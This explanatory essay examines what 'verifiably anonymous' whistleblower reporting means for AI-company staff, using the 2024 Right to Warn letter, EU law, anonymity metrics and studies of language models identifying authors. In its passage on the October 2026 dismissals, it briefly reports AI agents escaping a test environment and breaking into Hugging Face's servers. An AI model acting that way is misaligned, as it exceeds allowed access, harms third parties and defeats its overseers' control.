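# What "verifiably anonymous" reporting means: confidentiality, anonymity, unlinkability and who can verify them

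## What the 2024 letter asked for and what it left undefined

Whistleblowing means reporting wrongdoing or danger inside an organisation, usually one's own employer, to someone with the power to act. Many companies run hotlines or web forms for this, often through an outside vendor, and commonly promise anonymity because workers who give their names risk dismissal or a lawsuit. That promise can refer to quite different arrangements. The vendor may know the worker's name and have agreed not to pass it on, or the system may not ask for a name but still log the address of the worker's computer. In both cases, the worker mostly has to take the arrangement on trust.

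Daniel Kokotajlo, who worked on governance and forecasting at OpenAI, resigned in spring 2024 and refused to sign an exit agreement that would have barred him from criticising the company. According to *Right to Warn & Daniel Kokotajlo*, a case study by the AI whistleblower support organisation AIWI, his refusal put at risk equity worth roughly $1.7 to $2 million, about 85% of his family's net worth. After Vox reported on these agreements in May, OpenAI said it would not cancel anyone's vested equity. In the following weeks, Kokotajlo and Daniel Ziegler, a former OpenAI engineer, helped organise a group of current and former staff.

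### The letter and its conditional concession

*A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Hilton, Kokotajlo, Kumar and colleagues, 2024) is an open letter published on 4 June 2024. Thirteen people signed it, eleven of them current or former staff of OpenAI and two of Google DeepMind. Seven gave their names. The other six signed as "Anonymous", four of them listed as "currently OpenAI" and two as "formerly OpenAI". Nobody then working at OpenAI signed by name. The prominent AI researchers Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell endorsed the letter.

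The signatories argued that AI companies know much about the dangers of their systems that outsiders do not, and have only weak duties to tell governments. Employees are therefore among the few people who can hold the companies to account. But broad confidentiality agreements stop employees from speaking, and ordinary whistleblower law helps little because it focuses on illegal activity, and no law yet covers many of these risks.

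The 2024 letter asked companies to commit to four principles. The first would end agreements that forbid criticism of the company over risk, and the third would support a culture of open criticism. Under the second, a company would "facilitate a verifiably anonymous process" through which current and former employees could raise risk-related concerns with the company's board, regulators, and an independent organisation with relevant expertise. The letter did not define "verifiably anonymous".

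The omission matters because of the fourth principle, which would protect staff who publicly share confidential information about risks after other processes have failed. The signatories accepted that staff should first use "an adequate process for anonymously raising concerns" to the same three recipients once one exists. Until then, staff would remain free to go to the public.

The letter uses "verifiably" in its second principle but only "adequate" in its fourth, so it doesn't settle whether a reporting process must be verifiably anonymous before employees are expected to use it instead of going to the press. Suppose a company opens a web form that goes to all three recipients and calls it anonymous, but nobody outside the company can check that claim. An employee who goes straight to a newspaper has broken the bargain if the form is adequate as it stands, but has done nothing the signatories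 ruled out if it must also be verifiably anonymous. Both principles list the same recipients, which suggests that the signatories had one process in mind, but they did not say so.

OpenAI already had an anonymous hotline, the round-the-clock "Integrity Line", which it had opened that April. Its spokeswoman Lindsey Held pointed to the line in response to the letter. OpenAI says that reports of possible violations go to its compliance, legal, employee relations and security teams, and that some may reach the board's audit committee. These recipients do not include a regulator or an independent organisation, so the line did not meet the letter's second principle, however "verifiably" is defined.

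### What the signatories said about the phrase

William Saunders, a former OpenAI engineer, wrote the fullest commentary by a signatory, *My Perspective On "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence"*. He says the principles should let people deal with concerns without having to trust the company to handle them properly by itself: "trust is a poor way to relate to any corporation." Anonymity is meant to protect the employee from retaliation. Saunders also wanted each concern to go to the company and to outsiders at the same time, so that someone without a conflict of interest could judge it.

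His good example is an invented company that lets staff report anonymously and simultaneously to every board member, to an employee of a regulator if the concern is relevant to that regulator, and to a technical expert at a government body without regulatory power. His bad example is a phone line to a single board member "who can tell who the employee is" and who can also keep an embarrassing concern quiet. Sending the report to several recipients at once would make the concern harder to suppress, but the board member could still recognise the employee's voice.

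Saunders never explains "verifiably". He comes closest in his preamble, which concedes that the principles are not fully precise but adds that employees and the public should be able to tell whether a company is broadly respecting them. Applied to the second principle, that would mean that people outside management can find out whether the process is anonymous, but this is an inference from a general remark, and he doesn't draw it himself. In September 2024 he told a US Senate subcommittee that insiders need "a clear point of contact" and legal protection. He reprinted the letter as an appendix to *Written Testimony of William Saunders* (2024), again without explaining the word.

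The other signatories' published comments don't clarify the term either. *OpenAI #8* (2024), Zvi Mowshowitz's long commentary from the days after the letter, collects statements by Kokotajlo, Jacob Hilton and Neel Nanda. Hilton came closest to the subject when he complained that the public has no good way to tell whether a company is keeping its voluntary commitments, and that there may be no anonymous way to report conduct that isn't criminal. But he was writing about safety commitments in general and did not connect the two points. Ziegler likewise told CNN that it is hard to judge from the outside how seriously OpenAI takes its safety commitments.

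One reason nobody pressed them may be that the argument was about the fourth principle. Joshua Achiam, then at OpenAI, objected that the letter would give safety staff "carte blanche" to disclose confidential material on their own judgement. Mowshowitz also thought the fourth principle went too far, but considered the first three "entirely uncontroversial". He summarised the second as a request for "an anonymous mechanism", and AIWI shortened it to "anonymous reporting processes". Both left out "verifiably", the only part of the request that OpenAI's hotline could not meet simply by adding recipients.

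### One report, from device to recipient

An invented case helps show what there would be to verify. Ruth is an engineer at Larkfield, an AI developer with 2,000 staff, on a team of nine that tests new models for dangerous abilities. She learns that managers have cut one test from three weeks to four days. The test is meant to find out whether a model can help someone make a biological weapon. The safety document that Larkfield is about to publish still describes the three-week test. Thirty people can open the test schedule, and twelve were in the meeting where managers announced the cut.

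Ruth writes a page about this and attaches the schedule as a PDF. At 22:40 on a Tuesday she submits both through a web form that an outside vendor runs for Larkfield. The form doesn't ask for her name, but it gives her a case number and password so she can log in later and read any reply.

Ruth is the reporter, the vendor is the operator, and anyone who reads and handles her report is a recipient. The channel is the whole route the report takes, starting at her keyboard. An adversary is anyone who tries to find out who she is. The adversary she fears is her employer.

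If she types the report on her work laptop, Larkfield may have software there that records the pages she opens and the files she copies. Encrypting the connection to the vendor does not help, because the software can record her activity before the data is encrypted. On her own computer, the browser history and the saved PDF endanger her only if someone later examines the machine. The PDF is a risk on either device, because the server that holds the schedule may have logged her download, and the file's properties may include her user name and the minute she exported it. Information like this, which is about a report rather than in its text, is called metadata.

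If Ruth connected through the office network or the company's remote-access system, Larkfield's network staff could see that her machine reached the hotline vendor at 22:40, but they could not read what she sent. If she connected directly from home, her internet provider would see the same thing, and Larkfield normally would not.

The vendor receives the text and the PDF, along with the network address, the time and some details of Ruth's browser. The case number also lets the vendor link everything she later sends under it, even without her name. Ruth cannot see whether the vendor's staff delete her network address, keep it for a year or give it to Larkfield when asked.

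Larkfield's compliance officers, the first recipients, may get only the text and the attachment, but they know the company well enough to start guessing who the writer is. Thirty people had the schedule and twelve heard the announcement, so if Ruth quotes a remark from that meeting, the officers can narrow their search to those twelve. A regulator would know the company less well, so it would find guessing much harder, but it would also struggle to tell whether the writer works at Larkfield at all.

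Larkfield could find Ruth even if none of these parties had her name. It only needs a compliance officer to know when the report arrived and a colleague in security to look up who connected to the vendor at that minute. The two may well work together, since OpenAI's security team helps handle reports, and in many companies the security team also keeps the device and network logs.

### Two readings

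"Verifiably anonymous" could mean that somebody can verify the anonymity. In Ruth's case, a party other than Larkfield could check, for example, that the vendor discards her network address, without relying on Larkfield's or the vendor's word.

Or it could mean that somebody has verified the reporter. The recipients would then know that the report came from a member of Larkfield's staff, without learning which of the 2,000 wrote it.

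The signatories probably meant the first reading, because "verifiably" modifies "anonymous" and Saunders insisted on not having to trust the company. But their proposal also creates a need for the second. Saunders hoped the independent organisation would have enough credibility to announce that it had received a number of confidential concerns about a company. It could hardly do so without knowing that the concerns came from employees, and whether five reports came from five people or from one. The letter has the same problem on a small scale, because a reader who sees "Anonymous, currently OpenAI" four times has only the organisers' word that four such people exist.

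A channel can satisfy one reading but not the other. If Larkfield made Ruth log in with her staff account, the recipients could be sure that she worked there, but the company could look up who she was. Some techniques can prove that someone belongs to a group without revealing which member it is, but an ordinary hotline form does not do this.

### The dismissals of October 2026

A California law has required certain AI companies to set up anonymous reporting channels since the start of 2026, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Needs Whistleblowers to Expose Problems as Technology Grows*. The main open question for those companies is whether staff have reason to trust the channels.

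Staff still have reasons to want verifiably anonymous reporting. In January 2026 OpenAI fired a senior safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a product launch. The company cited sexual discrimination against a male employee, which she denies, and said the dismissal had nothing to do with her objections. Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026), in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, observe that almost nobody can prove such a firing was retaliation. If that is right, a law against retaliation will often come too late to help, and people who report concerns are safer if their employer never learns who they are.

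Around 1 October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three more people who worked on safety: Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak and Balesni had worked on the company's investigation of a July incident in which its AI agents escaped from a test environment and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Korbak was the technical contact for METR, the outside evaluator that OpenAI had asked to examine the incident.

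OpenAI said the three researchers had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures" (CBS News, *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information*, 2026). A week later it added that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" (ABC News, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, 2026). The company alleged a pattern of misconduct but gave no specifics (Forlini, *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, 2026).

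The researchers give a different account of the firings. Korbak says OpenAI told him verbally, not in writing, that it fired him for the way he communicated with METR, which was his job. Balesni says he heard that he had been "speaking too much to third party safety organizations" (quoted in Turner, Scorah and Koch, 2026, *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*). Wang says the company faulted her for opening an executive's email. She had received access to that inbox for recruiting, had asked the IT staff to remove that access, and reported the mistaken click within minutes. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a joint letter to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies, Korbak, Wang and Balesni wrote that the handling of the firings had left former colleagues "afraid to speak". They also denied leaking details of OpenAI's models to the news site The Information and said they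 did not know who had.

None of the three was an anonymous reporter. They dealt with outsiders under their own names and as part of their work, so their case does not test whether an anonymous channel would have protected anyone. It is still relevant to the demand because it may frighten the colleagues who remain, and because it shows what a phone can reveal even when messages are deleted. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*, OpenAI reportedly checked the researchers' personal phones and found disappearing messages switched on in their chats with Ryan Greenblatt, then at the safety group Redwood Research, on the encrypted messaging app Signal. The researchers say they never gave OpenAI's confidential information to anyone outside the company. Deleting the messages would have hidden what they wrote, but the phones still showed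 whom they had written to and that they had set the messages to disappear.

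## Confidentiality: the identity is known and its disclosure is restricted

Suppose that, instead of using the web form, Ruth had gone under her own name to Tom, one of Larkfield's compliance officers, and he had promised to keep her name to himself. Her report would be confidential but not anonymous. The Council of Europe's *Protection of whistleblowers*, which contains the commentary on a 2014 recommendation to its member states, distinguishes the two. In a confidential report, the recipient knows the reporter's name but will not disclose it without consent unless the law requires disclosure, while in an anonymous report "no one knows the source".

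Confidentiality is therefore a duty on someone who holds the identity. How well it protects the reporter depends on who holds the name, whom the holder may tell, which exceptions allow or force disclosure, and what happens if the holder breaks the duty. Tom's promise covers very little of this. He hasn't said whether his deputy can open the file, what he would do if a court asked for it, or what Ruth could do if he told her manager.

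### Article 16 of the EU directive

Directive 2019/1937, the EU's whistleblower directive, covers all four points. It requires member states to pass national laws protecting people who report breaches of EU law in certain fields. The EU's AI Act extends these protections to people who report violations of that act, as Richter and Kusner (2026) note in *Plausible Deniability Guarantees for Whistleblowers*.

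Under the duty of confidentiality in Article 16 of the consolidated text (European Union, 2024), only "authorised staff members competent to receive or follow up on reports" may learn who the reporter is, unless the reporter explicitly consents to wider disclosure. The same limit applies to any other information from which someone could directly or indirectly deduce the reporter's identity, so deleting the name is not enough. If Larkfield were subject to this rule, Tom could not forward Ruth's PDF to her manager with her user name still in the file's properties. He probably could not pass on a remark she quoted from the twelve-person meeting either, though Article 16 does not specify how small a group must be before a detail identifies someone.

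The exception is that a holder may disclose the identity without consent where EU or national law imposes a "necessary and proportionate obligation" to do so, in an investigation by national authorities or in court proceedings. One reason is that accused people have a right to defend themselves. If a prosecutor charged Ruth's manager over the shortened test, his lawyers might need to know who had accused him. The authority must normally warn the reporter first and explain its reasons in writing, but it can skip the warning if giving it would jeopardise the investigation or the case. The Council of Europe's commentary describes the same conflict between confidentiality and fair-trial rules, and adds that a judge may sometimes have to decide how much to reveal.

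Member states must also set "effective, proportionate and dissuasive" penalties for anyone who breaches the duty. The directive leaves the amounts to them.

How many people can lawfully know a reporter's name depends partly on the judgement of whoever holds it. Ireland's *Protected Disclosures (Amendment) Act 2022* places the duty of confidentiality on the person who receives the report, but lets them share the name with others they reasonably consider necessary for handling it. Transparency International's *Open, confidential or anonymous reporting?* notes that confidentiality gets harder to keep as more people learn of a report. The directive also requires organisations to keep a record of every report for as long as is necessary and proportionate, so a named reporter's identity is normally recorded too.

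### OpenAI's clauses on known identities

The confidentiality clause in OpenAI's Raising Concerns Policy, revised on 12 January 2026, has only one rule that applies to named reporters everywhere. Under that rule, OpenAI shares the information they provide, including names, with a limited number of people "on a strict need-to-know basis".

OpenAI does not list these people. Judging by the rest of the policy, they could include the investigating team, colleagues in HR and the manager who has to agree to the outcome. Concerns about AI safety go to Compliance and subject matter experts, and may then go to senior leadership, an internal Safety Advisory Group or a board committee. Some of these people may see the concern without the reporter's name, but the policy doesn't specify which.

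The consent rule appears only in the EU section of an appendix of country-specific terms. Under it, OpenAI promises not to disclose a reporter's identity, or information that would reveal it, to anyone beyond "authorized personnel" without the reporter's explicit consent, unless the law requires disclosure. The rule closely follows Article 16.

The difference could matter a good deal to a reporter. Suppose Larkfield had copied OpenAI's policy, and Ruth in San Francisco and a colleague in Dublin both gave their names when they reported the shortened test. Tom decides that their manager needs to know who complained in order to answer the complaint. He could name Ruth without asking her, but he would need the Dublin colleague's consent unless the manager counts as "authorized personnel", a term the policy does not define.

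Two other entries in the appendix limit a reporter's ability to keep their identity private. In Korea, OpenAI says it may need to confirm the identity of someone who reports workplace or sexual harassment, and that it will do so only when necessary and keep the information confidential. An employee there could therefore start out anonymous and later have to identify themselves. In the United Arab Emirates, OpenAI may have to give a reporter's identity to the government in an official investigation. The general clause mentions no such exception, but that doesn't mean none exists for American staff, since a court can order a company to hand over what it knows.

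AIWI criticised this arrangement in *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) because the consent rule appears only in the EU appendix, so employees elsewhere cannot tell whether they have similar protection. It found no broader framework for confidentiality in the policy and doubted that staff could enforce the company's promises. Internal policies generally create no enforceable rights unless they do so explicitly, and American employment contracts usually preserve management's discretion. OpenAI's policy makes retaliation punishable by dismissal but sets no penalty for an employee who merely reveals a reporter's name.

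AIWI calls OpenAI's policy the most comprehensive that any frontier AI company has published, and says OpenAI may also have unwritten safeguards. Those safeguards are of little use to someone deciding whether to give her name.

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety, was less critical. Its *Indicator Whistleblowing Policy Quality Analysis* (2025) gave OpenAI and Anthropic 10 for "Confidentiality Protection", the highest score in that category, while Meta received 8 and Google 2. That was before the revision, when OpenAI promised to treat concerns confidentially only "to the extent possible", and AIWI complained that the policy did not make clear who could access reporters' identities. The wording of the 2024 policy fits AIWI's complaint better than a top score.

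In *Indicator Whistleblowing policies* (2025), the institute also asked the companies about their own policies. OpenAI and Anthropic chose the answer that combined anonymous reporting, technical protections and confidentiality commitments for named reporters. Google DeepMind claimed anonymous reporting with technical protections, and xAI claimed anonymous reporting without specified protections. The questionnaire offered confidentiality only as an addition to anonymity, so a company that protected named reporters well but had no anonymous channel could not have reported that protection.

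### Could the holder name the reporter?

The 2024 policy prohibited OpenAI's staff from trying to find out who had made an anonymous report. The 2026 policy has no such ban. OpenAI now states instead that it cannot access the metadata that would identify an anonymous reporter.

This difference suggests a test for telling confidentiality from anonymity. If the reporter's name could come out because the holder changed his mind, a court ordered him to disclose it, or someone hacked his files, the report is at best confidential towards him. Otherwise, the reporter is anonymous towards him.

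Tom could name Ruth in all three situations. The penalties that the directive requires discourage him from changing his mind, but Article 16 allows for legal orders, and a hacker who steals the file has not promised confidentiality.

It is also hard to verify that someone will keep a secret. Anyone can check whether a published policy has a consent rule, and an auditor could read a log of who had opened Ruth's file. Neither check would show whether Tom had mentioned her name over lunch, or whether he might do so next year.

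Reporting is a mixed case when a hotline vendor knows the reporter's name and withholds it from the employer. If Ruth gives her name to the vendor's call handler, her report is confidential towards the vendor but anonymous towards Larkfield, as long as Larkfield cannot work out her name from the report or get it from the vendor. Safecall, a hotline vendor, mentions "semi-anonymous" as well as anonymous reporting in its *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs)*. That label would suit this case, but Ruth needs to know which company has her name and whether her employer can obtain it.

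The web form in Ruth's original case is less clear-cut. The vendor never asked for her name, but if it kept her home network address, a court could order the vendor to hand over the address and then order her internet provider to identify the customer. Identifying Ruth as the reporter would require both companies' records.

Putting a name in a sealed envelope keeps it confidential but doesn't make the reporter anonymous. Ruth could post Tom an unsigned report with her name in a sealed envelope, and ask him to open the envelope only if Larkfield later dismisses her. Tom doesn't know the name, but he can open the envelope at any time, and so can a court or a burglar. A good seal would at most show afterwards that someone had opened it. If Ruth instead sent her name in an encrypted file and kept the only key, Tom could not read it even under a court order. The file would leave her anonymous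 until she gave him the key.

An investigator may also correctly guess who wrote a report. Suppose Tom receives Ruth's unsigned report, recognises a remark from the meeting and her phrasing, and concludes that she wrote it. Nobody has breached confidentiality, because nobody disclosed her identity. But she is no longer anonymous to Tom, even if the form promised anonymity. OpenAI's old ban on seeking out reporters would not clearly have covered this, because Tom did not go looking. Under Article 16 he would at least have to keep his conclusion to himself.

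Ruth's manager might also guess who reported, without seeing the report. Richter and Kusner describe how this could happen even if a regulator keeps a report entirely secret. The company sees the regulator investigating it soon afterwards and, if only a few employees had the relevant information, can infer who reported.

They propose that the regulator choose its targets partly at random, so that a company cannot be sure that a report led to an audit. They measure the protection with a number δ between 0 and 1, which limits how far one additional report can change the probability of any set of possible audit decisions. They prove that watching the audits adds at most δ/2 to a company's chance of guessing correctly whether someone filed a particular report. If δ is 0.1, a company that would otherwise be right half the time could be right at most 55% of the time. The limit rises with each further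 report from the same person, reaching 65% for three reports.

This protection makes audits less likely to target the most-reported company. The simplest method is for the regulator to ignore the reports some of the time and pick a company at random. With ten companies and δ at 0.1, Richter and Kusner's result means that this method would select the most-reported company at most 20% of the time, compared with 10% by pure chance. They propose instead adding random noise to running totals of reports, which did much better in their simulations. This works best when one company has clearly more reports than the next, which may not happen often with few AI developers and few reports. The regulator still receives the reports, so if Ruth signed hers, she would have to trust it with her name.

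### What a known name makes possible

Follow-up is easier when the recipient knows who reported. Tom can phone Ruth, show her a document and ask which managers approved the change. A case number also lets Tom send written questions, but Ruth has to log in again to answer them. OpenAI warns that it may be unable to investigate a report that is too vague. It may ask anonymous reporters to meet an investigator, but they can decline. Under the EU directive, a named reporter who asks for a meeting can check, correct and sign the minutes.

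A name also helps the recipient judge whether to believe the report. Tom can confirm that Ruth works on the testing team, had access to the schedule and attended the meeting. He can also find out whether she has a long-running quarrel with the manager she accuses. With an unsigned report, he would have only the text and a PDF, which someone could have forged. Even if he believed it, he might not be able to discipline anyone based on it. The Council of Europe observes that it is sometimes impossible to act against a wrongdoer without relying on the whistleblower's evidence and revealing their identity.

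The most important benefit to the reporter may come later, if she loses her job. Under Article 21 of the directive, a person who shows that she made a report and then suffered harm, such as dismissal, does not have to prove that the two were connected. The court presumes retaliation, and the employer has to prove that it had good grounds. This partly solves the problem of proof that Sayidali, Ganz and Koch described in the United States.

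When an employer and a dismissed employee disagree about the reason for a dismissal, it matters which of them has to prove it. *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (Huo, 2026) describes such a dispute between OpenAI and three researchers it dismissed in October 2026. A rule like Article 21 would help in that dispute only if what the researchers had said counted as a protected report.

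An anonymous reporter would find it harder to use the presumption. If Larkfield dismissed Ruth after she used the web form, she could produce her case number and password as evidence that she made the report. Larkfield could reply that it had not known the report was hers and so could not have punished her for it. *How Important is Anonymity With Hotline Calls?*, an article from a hotline vendor, mentions cases in which only the hotline's staff knew the caller's name, and the employee's lawyer argued that the supervisor could have worked it out. Ruth would have to make a similar argument and show that her anonymity had failed.

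Ruth can report anonymously at first and give her name later, if an investigator needs to interview her or her job comes under threat. Once Tom knows who she is, she cannot become anonymous to him again.

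## Anonymity: the reporter cannot be picked out of a set of people

As Tom's correct guess showed, leaving her name off the report does not by itself make Ruth anonymous.

Pfitzmann and Hansen (2010), in *A terminology for talking about privacy by data minimization*, define a person as anonymous from an attacker's perspective if "the attacker cannot sufficiently identify the subject within a set of subjects". They call this set the anonymity set.

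The set consists of everyone who, as far as the attacker can tell, might have written the report. Ruth is anonymous only if the set includes other people. New colleagues don't help her if Larkfield knows they joined after the report arrived. Pfitzmann and Hansen assume that attackers forget nothing, so the set for a given report can shrink but never grow. It may shrink if Ruth sends a second report that the attacker can link to the first.

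The attacker's perspective includes everything the attacker knows or can observe. An attacker need not have bad intentions. In an interview with Bialski and Bachmann, *The terms of anonymity*, Hansen explains that the term can cover police who have a lawful reason to look. Tom would count too, even though he recognised Ruth's phrasing without trying to.

The word "sufficiently" allows for degrees of anonymity. Pfitzmann and Hansen first give a simpler definition without it, in which a person is either anonymous or not. They add "sufficiently" because an attacker may strongly suspect someone without being certain, and because some uses need a threshold at which anonymity begins. They don't say where that threshold lies. A court might want firm proof that Ruth wrote the report, but a manager choosing whom to leave off the next project might act on a hunch.

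### Anonymous to whom?

By this definition, "this report is anonymous" is an incomplete claim, because Ruth's report has a different anonymity set for each person who might try to identify her.

For a regulator, the set of possible reporters may include all 2,000 staff and outsiders posing as staff, but for the compliance officers it is only the twelve people at the meeting.

Pfitzmann and Hansen use "robustness" for how well anonymity survives a change such as a stronger attacker. If Ruth used the office network, her anonymity towards the compliance officers is not robust, because one of them could end it by talking to a colleague in security.

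A complete claim would therefore specify the adversary, what the adversary can see, and the people among whom the reporter is hidden. An example is "Compliance officers who see only the text cannot tell which of the twelve people at the meeting wrote it." This is less reassuring than "anonymous", but someone could check it.

### Measuring anonymity in bits

Measuring anonymity by counting the people in the set can badly overstate how well they are protected. *Towards an Information Theoretic Metric for Anonymity* (Serjantov and Danezis, 2002) shows this with one type of mix. A mix is a server that collects messages from many senders and forwards them in random order so that observers cannot match senders to messages. This type always keeps a few messages back for later rounds, so any message it has ever received might still be inside. The anonymity set for each outgoing message therefore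 includes everyone who has ever used the mix, and it grows without limit. But a message from long ago has almost certainly left already, so its sender adds practically nothing to anyone's protection.

Serjantov and Danezis instead use the probabilities that an attacker assigns to each person, and calculate the entropy of the whole set:

H = −Σ p log₂ p

Here p is the probability that a particular person sent the message. Multiplying p by its base-2 logarithm for each person, adding the results and reversing the sign gives the average amount of further information, in bits, that the attacker needs to identify the sender. One bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question that splits the possibilities evenly. If eight people are equally likely to be the sender, the attacker needs 3 bits, because three such questions narrow eight people to four, then two, then one.

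Serjantov and Danezis call the entropy the "effective size" of the set. Andersson and Lundin, in *On the Fundamentals of Anonymity Metrics*, object that a number of bits is not the size of a set. Raising 2 to the power of the entropy H gives a number of people, which is what "effective size" means below. An effective size of 8 means that the attacker is as uncertain as if eight people were equally likely to be the reporter.

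Suppose Larkfield's compliance officers receive a different unsigned report, about a security flaw that managers left unfixed before a launch. Forty people knew about the flaw, but the report mentions something that came up only at a meeting of eight. Marcus, one of the eight, objected aloud at the meeting. The officers judge that someone who objects openly is thirteen times as likely to write a report as someone who keeps quiet. That gives Marcus a probability of 13/20, or 0.65, of being the reporter, and each of the other seven 1/20, or 0.05.

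| What the officers take into account | Entropy | Effective size | Likeliest author |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forty people knew about the flaw | 5.32 bits | 40 people | 2.5% |
| The author was at the meeting of eight | 3 bits | 8 people | 12.5% |
| Marcus had objected aloud | 1.92 bits | 3.8 people | 65% |

The officers have gained 3.4 bits without a network log or any help from the vendor.

### The suspect behind the average

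The officers have one suspect at 65% and seven at 5% each. The effective size is 3.8, about the same as for four equally likely suspects, because entropy is an average over the whole set. Marcus can therefore learn little from it about his own position.

Tóth, Hornák and Vajda make this objection in *Measuring Anonymity Revisited* by comparing two systems that both have an entropy of 4.32 bits. In one, twenty people are equally likely to have sent a message, so an attacker who guesses will be right one time in twenty. In the other, the real sender has a probability of 50% and a hundred other people have 0.5% each, so an attacker who picks the most likely person will be right half the time.

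Adding people does not solve the problem either. Suppose the officers still gave Marcus 65% but spread the remaining 35% evenly over Larkfield's other 1,999 employees. The entropy would rise to 4.77 bits and the effective size to about 27, but Marcus would be as exposed as before. Pfitzmann and Hansen likewise say that a larger set does not help "likely suspects".

*Towards measuring anonymity* (Díaz, Seys and colleagues, 2002) proposes a measure with the opposite fault, because it ignores the size of the set. The measure divides the entropy by the highest value possible for that number of people, giving a score between 0, when the attacker is certain, and 1, when everyone is equally likely. The eight people at the meeting score 1.92/3, or 0.64, but two equally likely people score 1. Díaz and colleagues tentatively suggest 0.8 as an adequate score, while warning that the right minimum depends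 on the use and needs more testing. If only two people could have written a report and one of them was a 75% suspect, the score would still be just above 0.8, though few employees would call that anonymous.

Tóth and colleagues propose measuring anonymity by the highest probability that the attacker can assign to anyone. This suits whistleblowing better, since a reporter cares about her own risk and not about the average. A cap on that probability also guarantees a minimum entropy. If nobody exceeds 10%, the entropy is at least 3.32 bits, as with ten equally likely people. But high entropy does not guarantee a low maximum probability, as Marcus's case shows. Andersson and Lundin describe an older scale, designed for an anonymous browsing system called Crowds. On that scale, a user has "probable innocence" if the attacker assigns them a probability below one half, and Marcus does not meet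 even that standard.

Marcus may also not be the reporter. The probabilities describe what the officers believe, and the report may have come from a quiet colleague to whom they give 5%. She is then fairly well hidden, partly because they suspect Marcus, who could lose a promotion as a result. A channel that protects its users in this way can still harm someone who has never used it.

These measures all depend on the probabilities put into them. Serjantov and Danezis could derive theirs from the traffic passing through a mix. Nobody can calculate the odds that a person who objects in a meeting will later write a report, and the factor of thirteen is invented. Ruth can't work out her own figure because she doesn't know what the compliance officers remember about her. The arithmetic is useful for seeing which facts narrow the set most, but a company could not honestly publish a figure in bits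 for its hotline's anonymity.

### When the content gives the reporter away

All the evidence against Marcus came from the text of the report and what the officers already knew. The table would be the same even if the vendor had deleted every network address.

Technical work on anonymity mostly leaves aside what a message's content reveals about its sender. Pfitzmann and Hansen assume in their core definitions that the attacker learns nothing about the sender from the content. They note that encryption can hide content from people watching the network, but not from the recipient. Díaz and colleagues distinguish "connection anonymity", which concerns who is communicating with whom, from "data anonymity", which means removing identifying information from what people send, and they measure only connection anonymity. In the interview, Hansen gives the example of a message that contains the words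 "I am Marit". Encryption and mixing protect the message in transit, but anyone who can read it knows who sent it.

The text of a report can therefore identify its author even when the score for connection anonymity is good. Most reporters won't write their names, but including a fact that only they knew has the same effect.

Anthropic has an anonymous line for reporting breaches of its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's rules for managing dangerous AI capabilities. In a public online discussion, someone asked how the line would handle a report that revealed its author's identity. An Anthropic employee answered that the company could do little about the "only one person could have made this report" problem beyond its strong commitments not to retaliate, and invited suggestions.

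If only one person could have written a report, the entropy over possible authors is zero, whatever channel she uses. A promise not to retaliate protects a reporter whose identity the company knows, so it is not a form of anonymity, even a weak one. She has to trust the company to keep the promise, and an anonymous channel should have made that trust unnecessary.

The problem may be common at AI developers, where small teams do specialised work and companies restrict who can see it. A reporter can sometimes enlarge the set by leaving details out. If Ruth leaves the remark from the meeting out of her report, the officers have to consider all thirty people who could open the schedule instead of twelve, a gain of 1.3 bits. Pfitzmann and Hansen write that, unless people spread false information, collecting less data is the only general strategy for anonymity, because "all correct personal data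 help to identify". However, the details that identify a reporter are often the ones that make her report credible.

Ruth could also report to someone who knows less, such as a regulator, which could ask Larkfield for its test records without showing anyone her text. This helps only if the regulator's questions don't reveal what the report contained.

Employers can automate the search through access lists. OpenAI's security team gives the text of news stories based on leaks to a version of ChatGPT that can search internal documents, Slack messages and email, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI reportedly uses a "special version" of ChatGPT*, which relays reporting by The Information. The system finds files and conversations containing the leaked information and lists who had access to them. It is unclear whether OpenAI has caught anyone this way. This example involves leaks to the press, not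 hotline reports, but the same search would work on any report the security team could read.

### Identifying an author from a text

Even if many people knew the facts in a report, its wording, arguments and choice of details may still point to its author. Recent language models are good at using such clues.

Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier models need only one text*, gave models a single text and asked who wrote it. The models had no web access, list of candidates or samples of anyone's writing. The largest test used 15,136 reviews that 3,342 researchers had written for ICML 2020, a machine learning conference. Neither the reviews nor their authors' names had been public, so the models could not have memorised the answers.

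Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 named the right reviewer for 55% of the reviews. Claude Opus 5.5, released less than two months earlier, did so for 49%, and the open-weight model DeepSeek V4.1 Flash for 5%. On a separate collection of recent public texts, Fable 5.2 was right 87% of the time when its stated confidence was at least 25%. Someone trying to identify an author could therefore act only on answers that meet that threshold.

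An employer has a list of its staff, an advantage the models lacked in this test. When Desai and colleagues gave Fable 5.2 the conference's public list of 3,672 reviewers, its accuracy on a sample of 2,000 reviews rose from 55% to 76%. The highest possible accuracy was 84%, because some reviewers had kept their names off the list. Larkfield's list for Ruth's report has only twelve names.

The results depend heavily on how much an author has published. Desai and colleagues separately asked the model to rate how familiar each reviewer's name was. It identified who wrote 76% of the reviews by people it rated as most familiar and none of those by people it rated as unknown. An AI researcher with many papers and an active blog is therefore at greater risk from this method than an engineer who has published nothing. Length also mattered, and Ruth's report is a single page. Fable 5.2 identified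 who wrote 14% of short stories under 500 words and 43% of those over 4,000, though there were only about thirty stories in each group.

If Ruth has published nothing, a model relying only on its training data would probably fail to identify her. But Larkfield has years of her emails, chat messages and design documents, and could give a model writing samples from all twelve people at the meeting. Desai and colleagues did not test this, so they give no figure for a case like hers, but their findings on familiarity make it likely that samples would help.

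The models used more than style. Among 1,559 public reviews of journal articles, Fable 5.2 identified the reviewer in 80% of those that cited the reviewer's own work and in 17% of the others. *Large Language Models Threaten Double-blind Review* (Gloire and Mitra, 2026) looked specifically at ideas. An older model, Qwen2.5-72B, was given a paper's title and abstract and five possible authors, all experts on similar subjects. The model ranked the correct author first 42% of the time.

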